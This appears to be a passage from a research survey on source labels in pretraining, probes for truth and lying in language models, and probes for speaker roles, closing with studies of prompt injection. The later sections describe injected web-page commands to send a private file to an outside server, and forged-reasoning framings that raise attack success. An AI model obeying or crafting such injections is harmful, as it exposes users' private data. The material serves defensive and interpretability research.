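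Evidence that false statements cluster in real text is limited. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2.1% of events as certainly false. In 0.09% of pairs of events from the same article, both were marked false, about twice the rate expected if the labels were independent. At these rates, knowing whether one event is marked false saves only about 0.0003 bits in predicting whether another is, a few hundred times less than the saving in the toy model at ρ = 0.99. The saving would be larger over a long document full of falsehoods. These labels are also an indirect measure of false statements, because they record whether the text presents an event as having happened, and an article can truthfully report that something did not happen.

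Training on true statements alone can produce the same mechanism. The simplest version of the model learned the distinction even at ρ = 1, where it doesn't help predict the training data. A more flexible version, in which the researchers also trained the weights that control attention, lost the distinction. It quickly learned to attend only to the current token, so it had no access to the first statement and couldn't adjust when that statement was false.

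"True" in this model only means that an attribute usually follows its subject in the training data, so a common mistake would count as true.

### Pretraining with web addresses

A web page's address is a source label that developers already have. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the domain names out of the loss, and removed them for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The benefit didn't show in the average loss on held-out text, which was no higher for the ordinary model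 than for the one trained with domain names.

Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same average score, so the labels only needed to show which documents came from the same place. Keeping only the ending, such as "org", gave a smaller gain. But the trained model did respond to what the addresses implied. With a trivia site's address placed before the question, it answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly, compared with 53.6% with the address of an imageboard known for offensive posts and 54.7% with no address. This difference may reflect the kind of text the model predicts for each site more than which site it treats as reliable.

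Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the result with the same two-phase schedule, though they used different data and a different evaluation suite. Mixing 90% labelled with 10% unlabelled documents throughout training helped. With full web addresses as labels, their model needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark average of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Ratings of educational quality on a three-point scale didn't help, and neither did labels for topic and format.

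*Beyond URLs*, a follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), traced those failures to overly coarse labels. The table gives the average accuracy on nine benchmarks when the label comes before the text.

| Label | Coarse version | Fine version |
|---|---|---|
| Educational quality | 46.6% | 47.3% |
| Topic and format | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Web address | 47.2% (domain only) | 47.7% (full address) |

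Ordinary pretraining scored 46.7%. The differences are small, but most of the scores above that level are averages over three runs. Combining the address with the fine quality score brought no further gain. Full addresses also made the training loss fall faster. The researchers attribute this partly to copying, since an address often contains words from the page's title.

### Losing the ability to infer the source

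Training gives a model less incentive to infer a document's source if the label is always provided. When Gao and colleagues kept the domain names throughout training and then tested the model without them, its average score fell to 50.3%, well below the score from ordinary pretraining.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) examined this loss with artificial languages. Each text followed one of 32 grammars, determined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half the training texts began with labels that revealed some or all of these choices, and the other half began with blank tokens. The researchers gave each model the start of an unlabelled text and measured how often it completed the text grammatically.

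| Choices revealed by the labels | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 of 5 | 80% | 82% | 86% |
| 3 of 5 | 7% | 88% | 86% |
| All 5 | 0% | 74% | 82% |

Linear probes showed a similar pattern. After five tokens, probes on the models trained with three or five labels identified the grammar at about chance level, while probes on the model trained without labels did much better. The gap had largely closed after 50 to 100 tokens.

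To explain this, Higuchi and colleagues split the prediction of a continuation y from a prompt x into two parts, with j standing for the source:

p(y | x) = Σ_j p(y | x, j) · p(j | x)

The first factor is what the model expects from each source, and the second is its guess about which source it is reading. Labels make the first factor easier to learn, but a labelled example gives the model no practice at guessing the source. The model can easily guess the source from a long prompt, so it benefits from knowing more about each source, but it guesses badly from a short prompt and the benefit disappears. This agrees with the web-address experiments of Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, where the gain appeared when five worked examples came before each question but was negligible without them.

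The four models' average losses on unlabelled text differed by less than 0.001 at every position the researchers report, yet one model completed short prompts correctly 81% of the time and another never did. A complete failure to infer the grammar seems unlikely to explain this, because it should make the next token harder to predict. Small errors may compound, since one wrong token makes the whole completion ungrammatical.

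Labels didn't weaken source inference in every experiment. Fan and colleagues gave their models up to the first 100 tokens of a document with an empty label, and trained probes to identify the document's quality or author. The probes did better on models pretrained with web addresses than on the ordinary model. These texts were long enough for the grammar models to have recovered too, so the findings are compatible.

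Fan and colleagues also tried putting the label after the text and including it in the loss, so that the model had to predict the label from the text. This helped with some labels, such as the coarse quality score, and reduced the training tokens needed by up to 20%, compared with 40% for the best labels placed before the text. With fine quality scores, the model predicted the label very accurately, but its average benchmark score was only 0.1 points higher than with ordinary pretraining. Probes for a document's topic also did worse on this model than on the one trained with coarse scores, which suggests that learning to predict quality in such detail made the model learn other features less well.

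## Probing studies of truth and falsehood

If large language models learn a truth feature, as Ravfogel and colleagues' toy transformer did, a probe should find it. Since 2023, many researchers have looked for one by training probes on statements with known truth values. They disagree about whether a successful probe detects truth or a cue that correlates with truth in the probe's training data.

### How a linear probe is trained and scored

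A researcher gives the model labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and records the activations at one layer. Most studies use the last token, because only there has the model read the whole sentence. If h is the vector of activations and μ is its average over the training statements, a linear probe estimates the probability that a statement is true as

p(true | h) = σ(w·(h − μ))

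where σ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts only w and leaves the language model unchanged. The vector w is the probe's candidate for a truth direction.

The usual metric is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC near 0 means the probe ranks the statements backwards. AUC depends only on the ranking, so if all of a probe's scores shift upwards on a new topic, it can have an AUC of 1 and still classify every statement there as true.

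A probe has to be scored on statements outside its training set, because a linear probe can nearly always fit any set of labels, even random ones, when the activations have more dimensions than there are training statements. For example, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on 1,116 statements about cities, using activations with 4,096 dimensions.

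### When the probe or the dataset explains the score

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control tasks mentioned earlier, which show how much of a probe's score could come from memorising words. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and trained others to predict a tag randomly assigned to each word. They defined selectivity as the difference in accuracy between the two tasks.

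A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4.5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left its part-of-speech accuracy almost unchanged and reduced its control accuracy to 80.6%. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective.

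Control tasks can show that a probe has too much freedom, but not that a dataset is confounded. If the true statements in a dataset also happen to be longer, a probe that detects length will pass the control task. Researchers who suspect a particular confound can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states, so the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they detect more than position.

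*Rift* (2026) trained probes to separate a 1.5-billion-parameter model's honest answers from its lies, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. At intermediate layers, probes trained on one subject reached an AUC of 1.0 on the other two. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper concedes that the probes may have learned the template instead of deception.

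### The early case for a general truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to rule out such confounds by using simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. They studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons could classify statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

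To test whether its probes detected plausibility rather than truth, *The Geometry of Truth* also trained some on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. Negated sentences show this correlation. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false.

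To test causation, Marks and Tegmark showed the models labelled examples followed by a new statement, and shifted the activations on that statement along a candidate direction. An effect of 0 means the model's verdict did not change. An effect of 1 means it called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. They compared logistic regression, the probe described above, with a simpler method that subtracts the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones.

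| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two methods classified the statements about equally well, but in the 13B model their directions differed greatly in causal effect. Logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features that overlap with truth. This improves classification but can move the direction away from the one the model uses.

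The last row shows that the causal test can confirm that a direction affects the output without identifying what the direction represents. A direction learned from text that was neither true nor false still changed many verdicts, probably because likelihood and truth are strongly correlated (r = 0.95) in the Spanish statements used for the test. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" because their statements are uncontroversial.

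### Negation, counting and new tasks

Levinstein and Herrmann found that an influential set of early truth probes lost about 20 points of accuracy on statements negated with "not". Poulis and colleagues found a similar problem in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, where a probe trained on plain statements about cities had an AUC near 0 on negated ones. The probe may have detected something like the association between Paris and France, which indicates truth in a plain statement and falsehood in a negated one. By the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement.

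Other failures persisted in later layers. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on statements that listed five cities, whereas a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model therefore represented truth in the harder statements, but in a different direction. When the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, the truth direction for simple facts also changed, becoming almost perpendicular to the one found without that question.

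Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those and biology or mathematics questions. The title somewhat overstates how close to orthogonal the probe directions were. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 0 means perpendicular, but two random directions in a space of that size would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A probe trained on six datasets didn't work well on the seventh, but one trained on all seven did only slightly worse than separate probes for each dataset.

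This last result fits a compromise that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They argue that both general and specific truth directions exist, so a probe trained on one kind of truth may pick up a mixture of them. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, but a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one.

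A linear probe can add several specific directions together, so a joint probe doesn't show that the model uses a general truth feature. Ying and colleagues tested this in an 8B model by steering, or adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. Specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects change the odds by only about 5% and 7%, so they are weak evidence about either kind of direction. If they hold up, the general direction is decodable but the model doesn't use it to answer correctly.

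### Truth, belief and expectation

The two datasets where Ying and colleagues' probes failed are also the ones where it is least clear what counts as a lie. In the sycophancy dataset, a user who claims expertise suggests an answer to a science question. If the model then abandons its original answer for the user's, the label is "lie". But an expert's opinion is evidence, and the model may sometimes have come to represent the user's answer as true, in which case a truth probe would be right not to flag the response.

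In the other dataset, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, and a true statement counts as a lie because it violates the user's expectation. A probe should therefore score near 0 if it tracks only literal truth and near 1 if it tracks only compliance with expectations. The probes scored 0.55, which suggests that they track neither cleanly. Conversely, a probe trained on this dataset scored 0.28 on ordinary truths.

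Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether probes trained on correctness detect correctness or the model's own opinion. The two usually agree, so such a probe could be detecting either. Lu sampled eight answers to each of many questions about mathematics and films, took one correct and one incorrect answer per question, and asked the model whether each was right. Lu then examined correct answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. Directions trained only on correctness labels in one subject and tested on the other ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones in all eight transfers across four models. The AUC for this reversed ranking ranged from 0.57 to 0.87.

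The probe is relying on a proxy cue, which isn't surprising here. The conflict cases contain only questions on which the model is confidently wrong, so a probe that read the model's opinion perfectly would get every one of them wrong. Such a probe would be useful for detecting lies, since a lying model says something other than what it believes, but it would miss any error the model makes confidently.

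A probe can also fail under conflict because of its training set, even when the model represents the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on contexts where a model complies with its instructions. In these contexts, the true answer and the prescribed answer are perfectly linked, so testing on similar contexts cannot reveal which one the probe reads. A new probe, trained with added labelled examples from a conflicting context, recovered the truth with an AUC of 1.0 in the main model's last layer. Its training set was also larger, so the new kind of example may not explain all of the improvement.

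### Retraining the probes on altered text

None of these transfer tests shows whether the model's representation changed or the old probe no longer fitted it. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training new probes on altered versions of the statements. If even a new probe separates true and false statements poorly, the representation has probably deteriorated.

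The researchers tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. True-False, the simplest of their four datasets, contains short statements about subjects such as cities and animals. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, OpenBookQA requires some reasoning, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. For these last three, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers.

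They altered the text in five ways:

- typing errors, with one to five random character edits;
- stray punctuation, inserted every 25 characters in the mildest version and every 5 in the harshest;
- negation, which reverses the truth value;
- the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda;
- machine translation into French and Spanish.

To compare these changes on one scale, they used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was to the model. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They checked this measure against OLMo's published training data and found that versions with lower perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were more common there (r = −0.69).

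Haller and colleagues used a linear probe, a small neural network, and P(True), which asks the model whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. On the original True-False statements, all three reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC then fell as perplexity rose. They fitted a line to each decline, with a more negative slope meaning a faster decline. For the neural-network probe on the same model, the slope was −0.43 on True-False, −0.46 on TruthfulQA, −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −1.76 on MMLU.

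They call these slopes standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor equals a correlation and can't go below −1. Their scaling must be different, so the slopes are safer as rankings than as sizes. The effect of scale on True-False depends on the method:

| Llama model | Neural-network probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
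| 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |

The largest model appears the most fragile when measured with probes but the most robust when measured by its own answers. The choice of layers may explain this difference. Haller and colleagues searched layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth from the end and the last. These layers cover the second half of the 32-layer 8B model well, but they leave out everything between layers 28 and 72 in the 80-layer 70B model. Ying and colleagues compared layers throughout a model of the same design as the 70B and got their best results at layer 33, inside that gap. The 70B model's activations also have twice as many dimensions as the 8B model's, which makes it easier for a probe to fit noise.

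Low slopes also need careful interpretation. The researchers left the 1B model out of the comparison because its AUC on the original statements was only 0.59, so it had little room to fall. The linear probes for the Gemma models have slopes of 0.00, with standard errors of 0.00, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. These slopes make the models look very robust, but an AUC that doesn't change at all under heavy corruption may mean that the probe never learned to separate the statements.

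### Whether falling separability means shallow knowledge

Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge tied to the wording of their training data. To support this, they repeated the MMLU test using only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The AUC was higher on these questions but fell at least as fast, with slopes of −0.67 for both P(True) and the neural-network probe, compared with −0.59 and −0.53 on the full set. The model's representation of truth therefore degrades even for questions it answered correctly. However, the model gave those correct answers to the original questions, so the comparison doesn't show that it could still answer the altered ones when its representation of truth collapsed.

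The model may have trouble reading the altered sentences. A person who can't decipher a sentence with punctuation after every fifth character can't judge its truth, however well they know the subject. Random character edits can also change the facts, for example by altering a digit in a date. If a second probe, trained to identify the topic of the same altered statements, still did so easily while truth remained hard to decode, poor reading would be a less likely explanation.

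The translation results are the best evidence against the explanation that the AUC fell because the model couldn't follow the text. Translating the text into French and Spanish didn't measurably raise perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B, so the model seems to have followed it, but the AUC fell more than perplexity would predict. Translation errors may account for some of this. The paper's own account is that separability falls because text becomes less familiar. The translation results weaken that account too, because separability fell without a measurable rise in perplexity. Topics with lower perplexity also didn't have more robust representations. Perplexity combines misspelling, odd syntax and rare subject matter in one number, and these may affect a model in different ways.

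Reading only the final token may also miss information, because one activation vector has to summarise the whole text. High-school world history had one of the steepest slopes, −2.04, and its items were about eleven times as long as those in sociology, where the slope was −0.57. The researchers also chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, although a model might need more layers to process a garbled sentence. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes decodable later for statements that take more steps to check. But P(True) also declined, and it isn't restricted to one token or layer, so a poor readout can't explain the whole effect in the 8B model.

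Negation did not degrade the new probes' performance, although earlier probes had failed on negated statements. Those failures came from the probes rather than the model, which supports the decision to retrain. For the other alterations, the experiment shows that truth becomes harder to decode when the presentation changes, but not that the model has switched to a proxy cue. Stray punctuation, for example, makes every cue in the sentence harder to read without making plausibility and truth point to different answers.

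### When a harmfulness direction appears

Most studies that probe for truth examine a finished model, so they can't show when in training a feature appeared. In a LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace tracked another safety-relevant distinction, between harmful and harmless requests, through 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B. For each version, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, both for harm in general and for seven categories, including violence, hate speech and privacy violation.

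The AUC for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests was already around 0.9 when the model's weights were still close to their random starting values, before it could have learned anything about harm. The two kinds of request came from different datasets, and their vocabulary was enough to separate them. After another model reworded the test requests, some of the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but those for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum.

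A stricter test paired harmful requests with harmless versions that had the same sentence structure. The AUC began near chance and rose during training, roughly as expected if the model were learning what harm is. When the harmless versions also had different phrasing, the AUC was again high early in training, because sentence structure separated the two groups. The direction therefore passes a test on new data late in training.

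Maruyama and Pace also added directions from six stages of training to the activations of the finished chat model. The earliest directions either made its output incoherent or had no reliable effect on how often it refused requests. Directions from step 100,000 onwards had modest, predictable effects, and directions from after post-training had much stronger effects. Pushing the activations towards harm could make the model refuse nearly every request, but pushing them the other way lowered the refusal rate only slightly from its usual 31%.

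The test used the finished model throughout, so the results do not establish that the model learned to use harmfulness by step 100,000 and relied on it more after post-training, when refusing the right requests began to affect the loss. The directions changed between phases of training, most sharply at the start of post-training, so an early direction could represent harm in the early model but not in the final one. Steering each saved version with its own direction would distinguish a change in how much the model relies on harmfulness from a change in the direction that represents it. A model without chat training would need a different measure of behaviour, since it rarely refuses anything.

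## Probing studies of who is speaking in a prompt

Speaker role is easier to study with probes than truth, because a researcher can't make a true statement false without changing its words. Software inserts the role tags, so the researcher can put the same passage under any tag and always know which role it is supposed to have.

### Isolating the effect of a tag

Tag and style nearly always agree in real conversations, so a probe trained on them could score well by using style alone. Ye and colleagues therefore trained their role probes on ordinary web text. For each model, they took 250 passages and made five copies of each, with a different tag on each copy: system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer to the user, or tool output. The copies have identical words, so the probe can't use style to tell them apart.

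Position could still reveal the role, because some models place the answer after a block of reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers filled that block with random text and put matching filler in front of the other copies. They left out the activations on the filler and the tags, so the probe learned only from a tag's effect on the words it encloses.

For each token, the probe turns the activations h into a probability for every role r:

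p(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k·h + b_k)

Training adjusts the vector w_r and the offset b_r for each role. The sum runs over all roles k. A token's reasoning score is the probability of the reasoning role, and its user score is the probability of the user role.

The method works only if a model separates the roles linearly. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that all the models tested clearly separate user text from their own answers. Fewer models separate reasoning as clearly, but gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, does so unusually well.

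### One conversation under three sets of tags

The researchers applied the probes to a conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. With the correct tags, the average reasoning score was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the answers. The probes' training data contained no conversations, so they worked on new data. But this test could not show whether the tags or the style of the text produced the scores.

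They then removed all the tags, and the reasoning-style text still scored 83% as reasoning. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user tags, which labeled every word as the user's. The reasoning-style text scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. Similarly, text in the style of the model's answers scored 92% as answer text inside user tags.

To check that the result wasn't peculiar to one conversation, the researchers took 200 real conversations, had each of four models write its own replies, and compared the user's text under user tags with the same text under tool tags. Putting the user's text under tool tags resembles a prompt injection.

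| Model | User score under user tags | User score under tool tags | Tool score under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the tags determined the scores, the middle column would be close to 0% and the last close to 100%.

Position was the dominant cue for the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input had a system score near 100%, and the score fell steadily with distance from the start. A correctly tagged system prompt inserted 100 tokens in scored about 5%. The probe did not learn this cue from its training data, where position was the same for every role.

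### Whether the role boundary is absent

Ye and colleagues conclude that "the boundary does not exist in latent space" (the space of the model's activations), but their probes are evidence against a literal reading of this. On neutral web text, a linear probe can identify which tag encloses a passage, so the activations must contain that information. The table also shows that tool tags lower the user score and raise the tool score in all four models. For gpt-oss-20b, the odds that the text comes from a user fall from roughly 330:1 to about 7:1, which is a large change even though the probability stays high.

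The results do show that style has a stronger effect than the tag on the direction the probe reads. Another direction could still carry the tag. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and code both tag and style as +1 for "user" and −1 for "tool":

h = tag × (1, 1) + style × (3, 0)

On neutral text, style is 0, so a probe that adds the two coordinates identifies the tag perfectly. On conversations, the same probe outputs 2·tag + 3·style. A user-style command inside tool tags then scores −2 + 3 = +1, and the probe classifies it as user text, even though the second coordinate is still −1 and identifies the tag correctly. The published scores are equally consistent with this network and with one in which tag and style share a single direction and the weaker cue is lost.

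A researcher could tell the two networks apart by training a new probe on conversations in which every style appears under every tag. Haller and colleagues retrained their truth probes on altered text for a similar reason. If the new probe recovered the tag from user-style text in tool output, the distinction would be decodable even when style and tag conflict, and the fault would lie in later computation that doesn't use it. Ye and colleagues don't report such a probe.

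The success of the original probes on neutral text also makes it unlikely that models with 20 to 120 billion parameters simply lack the capacity to represent the tag. They may still lack the capacity to represent it separately from style, but chat training also puts little pressure on them to separate the two.

### A second study with a different meaning of role

In *Readable Before Actionable* (October 2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues trained probes to read what they call source role. The probes kept working when the text's format suggested the wrong role, which seems at first to contradict Ye and colleagues.

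In the main test, every prompt is a user message containing a command, such as one to add two numbers. The user asks the model either to carry out the command or to summarise a note containing it. The command's role is instruction in the first case and data in the second. In both roles, the command appears either plain or in quotation marks. Sixty commands, six sets of phrasings, two roles and two formats give 1,440 prompts per model. The probe reads the activations on the last token before the model responds.

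In the strictest version, quotation marks appeared mostly with one role in the training data and mostly with the other in the test data, so a probe that had learned to detect quotation marks would fail. The probes reached an AUC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier given no activations and only seven structural features, such as length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508, about the same as guessing.

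Ye and colleagues use "role" to mean the tag that encloses a passage, while Yu and colleagues use it to mean whether the trusted request makes the passage an instruction or data. Yu and colleagues' main test keeps the role tag fixed, and the competing cue is a pair of quotation marks rather than a style of writing. A model could pass this test perfectly and still mistake text from a web page for a message from its user.

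The low baseline is also less informative than it looks, because none of its seven features includes any words. Requests to execute something use different verbs from requests to summarise it, so a classifier given those verbs might do well. The probes don't depend on particular verbs, since they transferred to phrasings left out of their training, with AUCs of 0.951 and 0.943. But they may detect what kind of task the user has set, which is close to what Yu and colleagues mean by role. Any model that follows requests has to represent the kind of task, so in this report's terms it is a forced distinction, while the tag is an optional one.

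#### Readable and used

They also tested whether the model uses the role direction, the difference between its average activations on instructions and on data. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In each pair of prompts, one called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. Copying only the component along the role direction, at layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B, switched the choice of tool in 82% to 98% of pairs, compared with 4% to 7% when everything except that component was copied. In layers 8 to 16, the same patch never switched the choice.

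This result is odd for a role direction, because both prompts are user instructions and differ in the tool they require. A direction that switches the tool so reliably probably also carries information about the next action. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the patch tests sensitivity along the direction and does not isolate a difference in role.

Attacks on agents provide a more direct test. On simple prompts containing injected commands, reducing the activations' component along the role direction cut the attack success rate from 46% to 26% without affecting ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools over several steps, the same kind of edit barely changed the attack success rate, which was 34.6% without an edit and 33.8% with it. Editing along a random direction gave 34.2%. Editing along a direction computed from earlier successful and failed attacks in the same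 environment lowered the rate to 21.2%.

Although editing the role direction did not change whether attacks succeeded, the direction did distinguish successful attacks from failed ones on AgentDojo, with an AUC of 0.727 at the layer the researchers edited.

### What happens when only the tag changes

Researchers can also measure a tag's importance without examining the model's internals, by changing only the tag and comparing the outputs. A system prompt normally comes first, has the system tag and has a label that makes it read like a policy, so any of these three features could be the reason when a model ignores it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied the three features separately in 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters.

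Each scenario contains conflicting instructions, for example to capitalise the same field name in different ways. Software checked which instruction each of nearly 1.9 million replies followed. When two conflicting instructions were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. When the instructions were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did.

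To isolate the effect of the tag, Laddha and colleagues put an operator's policy at the start of the conversation, either in the system message (the developer message in gpt-oss) or, with the same wording and label, in a user message. On tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to save a file, models followed the policy less often when it had the more authoritative system or developer tag. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with and without reasoning.

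The tag therefore affects behaviour, so the network probably retains some trace of it. But the effect goes against the order of authority developers intend. A developer who checked only whether tags make a difference would find a large one and could be wrongly reassured.

Model families also handled order differently. When a policy sent first in the system message conflicted with later messages, the Qwen models followed the later messages in most cases, while the gpt-oss models followed the policy in most of the conflicts in which they acted. Models rarely told the user that instructions conflicted. At most 2.9% of replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the problem or hedged.

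#### Flagging an error under another role

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found that role also affects whether a model corrects errors. They inserted a false statement, such as a wrong product in an arithmetic problem, into a model's reasoning, and kept the problems where the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its work. In some runs they also repeated the statement verbatim as a user message, a tool result or a block of saved memory in a system message.

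The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of them, at least one external role significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the statement. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two combinations already had high explicit rejection rates of 67% and 77%.

Repeating the statement also draws attention to it, so a control experiment repeated it inside the model's own reasoning. This raised the rate by only 7 points in Qwen2.5-72B, which is not statistically significant. Another experiment on the same model tested the effect of the role separately from that of the visible boundary around the statement. The rate was 17% with no repetition, 33% to 40% when brackets or other neutral markers enclosed a repeated copy, and 70% when the copy was in the system message as saved memory. Marking the statement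 off from the surrounding text therefore accounted for 16 to 23 points of the 53-point gain. Some of the rest came from the word "memory", since a nonsense label in the same system message worked less well.

The models' final answers hardly improved. The models often reached the right result without mentioning the false statement, so the role mainly affected whether they flagged the error. A probe on the last layer also failed to predict which individual errors the model would flag.

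These results may differ from those of the role probes, which changed little when the tag did, because the text was different. Long passages of reasoning have a strong style, whereas a wrong multiplication is only a few tokens long and doesn't sound like any particular speaker. It therefore resembles the neutral web text on which a probe can detect the tag. If a model adds up the evidence from the tag and the style, the tag will matter most when the style is least distinctive. Repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment with false statements written in different styles would test this.

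#### Boundaries inside a user message

The source of the text in a prompt can change without a tag to mark it, for example when a user pastes in a document and types a comment underneath. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026, *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*) asked 20 models to edit pasted text that was followed by an unrelated comment. When only a line break separated the two, the models worked the comment into the edited document in 8% to 67% of cases. Adding a blank line didn't reduce the error significantly in any model. Explicit markers around the pasted text reduced it significantly in 19 of the 20, for instance from 19% to 2% in Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32% to 12% in GPT-5.6-sol.

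A comment that suited the document, such as a code comment after a program, appeared in the result significantly more often in 17 of the models. The markers were ordinary text rather than role tags, but the pattern is similar. Both an explicit boundary and a resemblance between the two sources change what models do.

### From role scores to successful attacks

The most practically important claim is that role confusion causes prompt injection. To test it, Ye and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b act as an agent that summarises web pages. Each page contained the same command to send a private file to an outside server. They varied only the text around the command, using 212 framings that presented it as coming from a user, a tool, the model itself or nobody in particular. The real tag always marked the page as tool output.

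The attack succeeded more often when the words of the command had a higher average user score, measured before the model had generated anything. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 2% in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest. Attacks using forged reasoning, which imitates the way a model thinks, also succeeded more often as the reasoning score increased, rising from 9% to 90% across 626 attempts. The forged passages had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Rewording them to remove the style while keeping the argument lowered the score to 29%.

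Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to two newer models and found a weaker association. On Qwen3.6-35B, the system score separated attacks from harmless text with an AUC of 0.82 for attacks that succeeded and 0.63 for attacks that failed. On Gemma 4 26B, the AUCs were 0.80 and 0.76. These results only partly support the original finding, because it concerned the user score.

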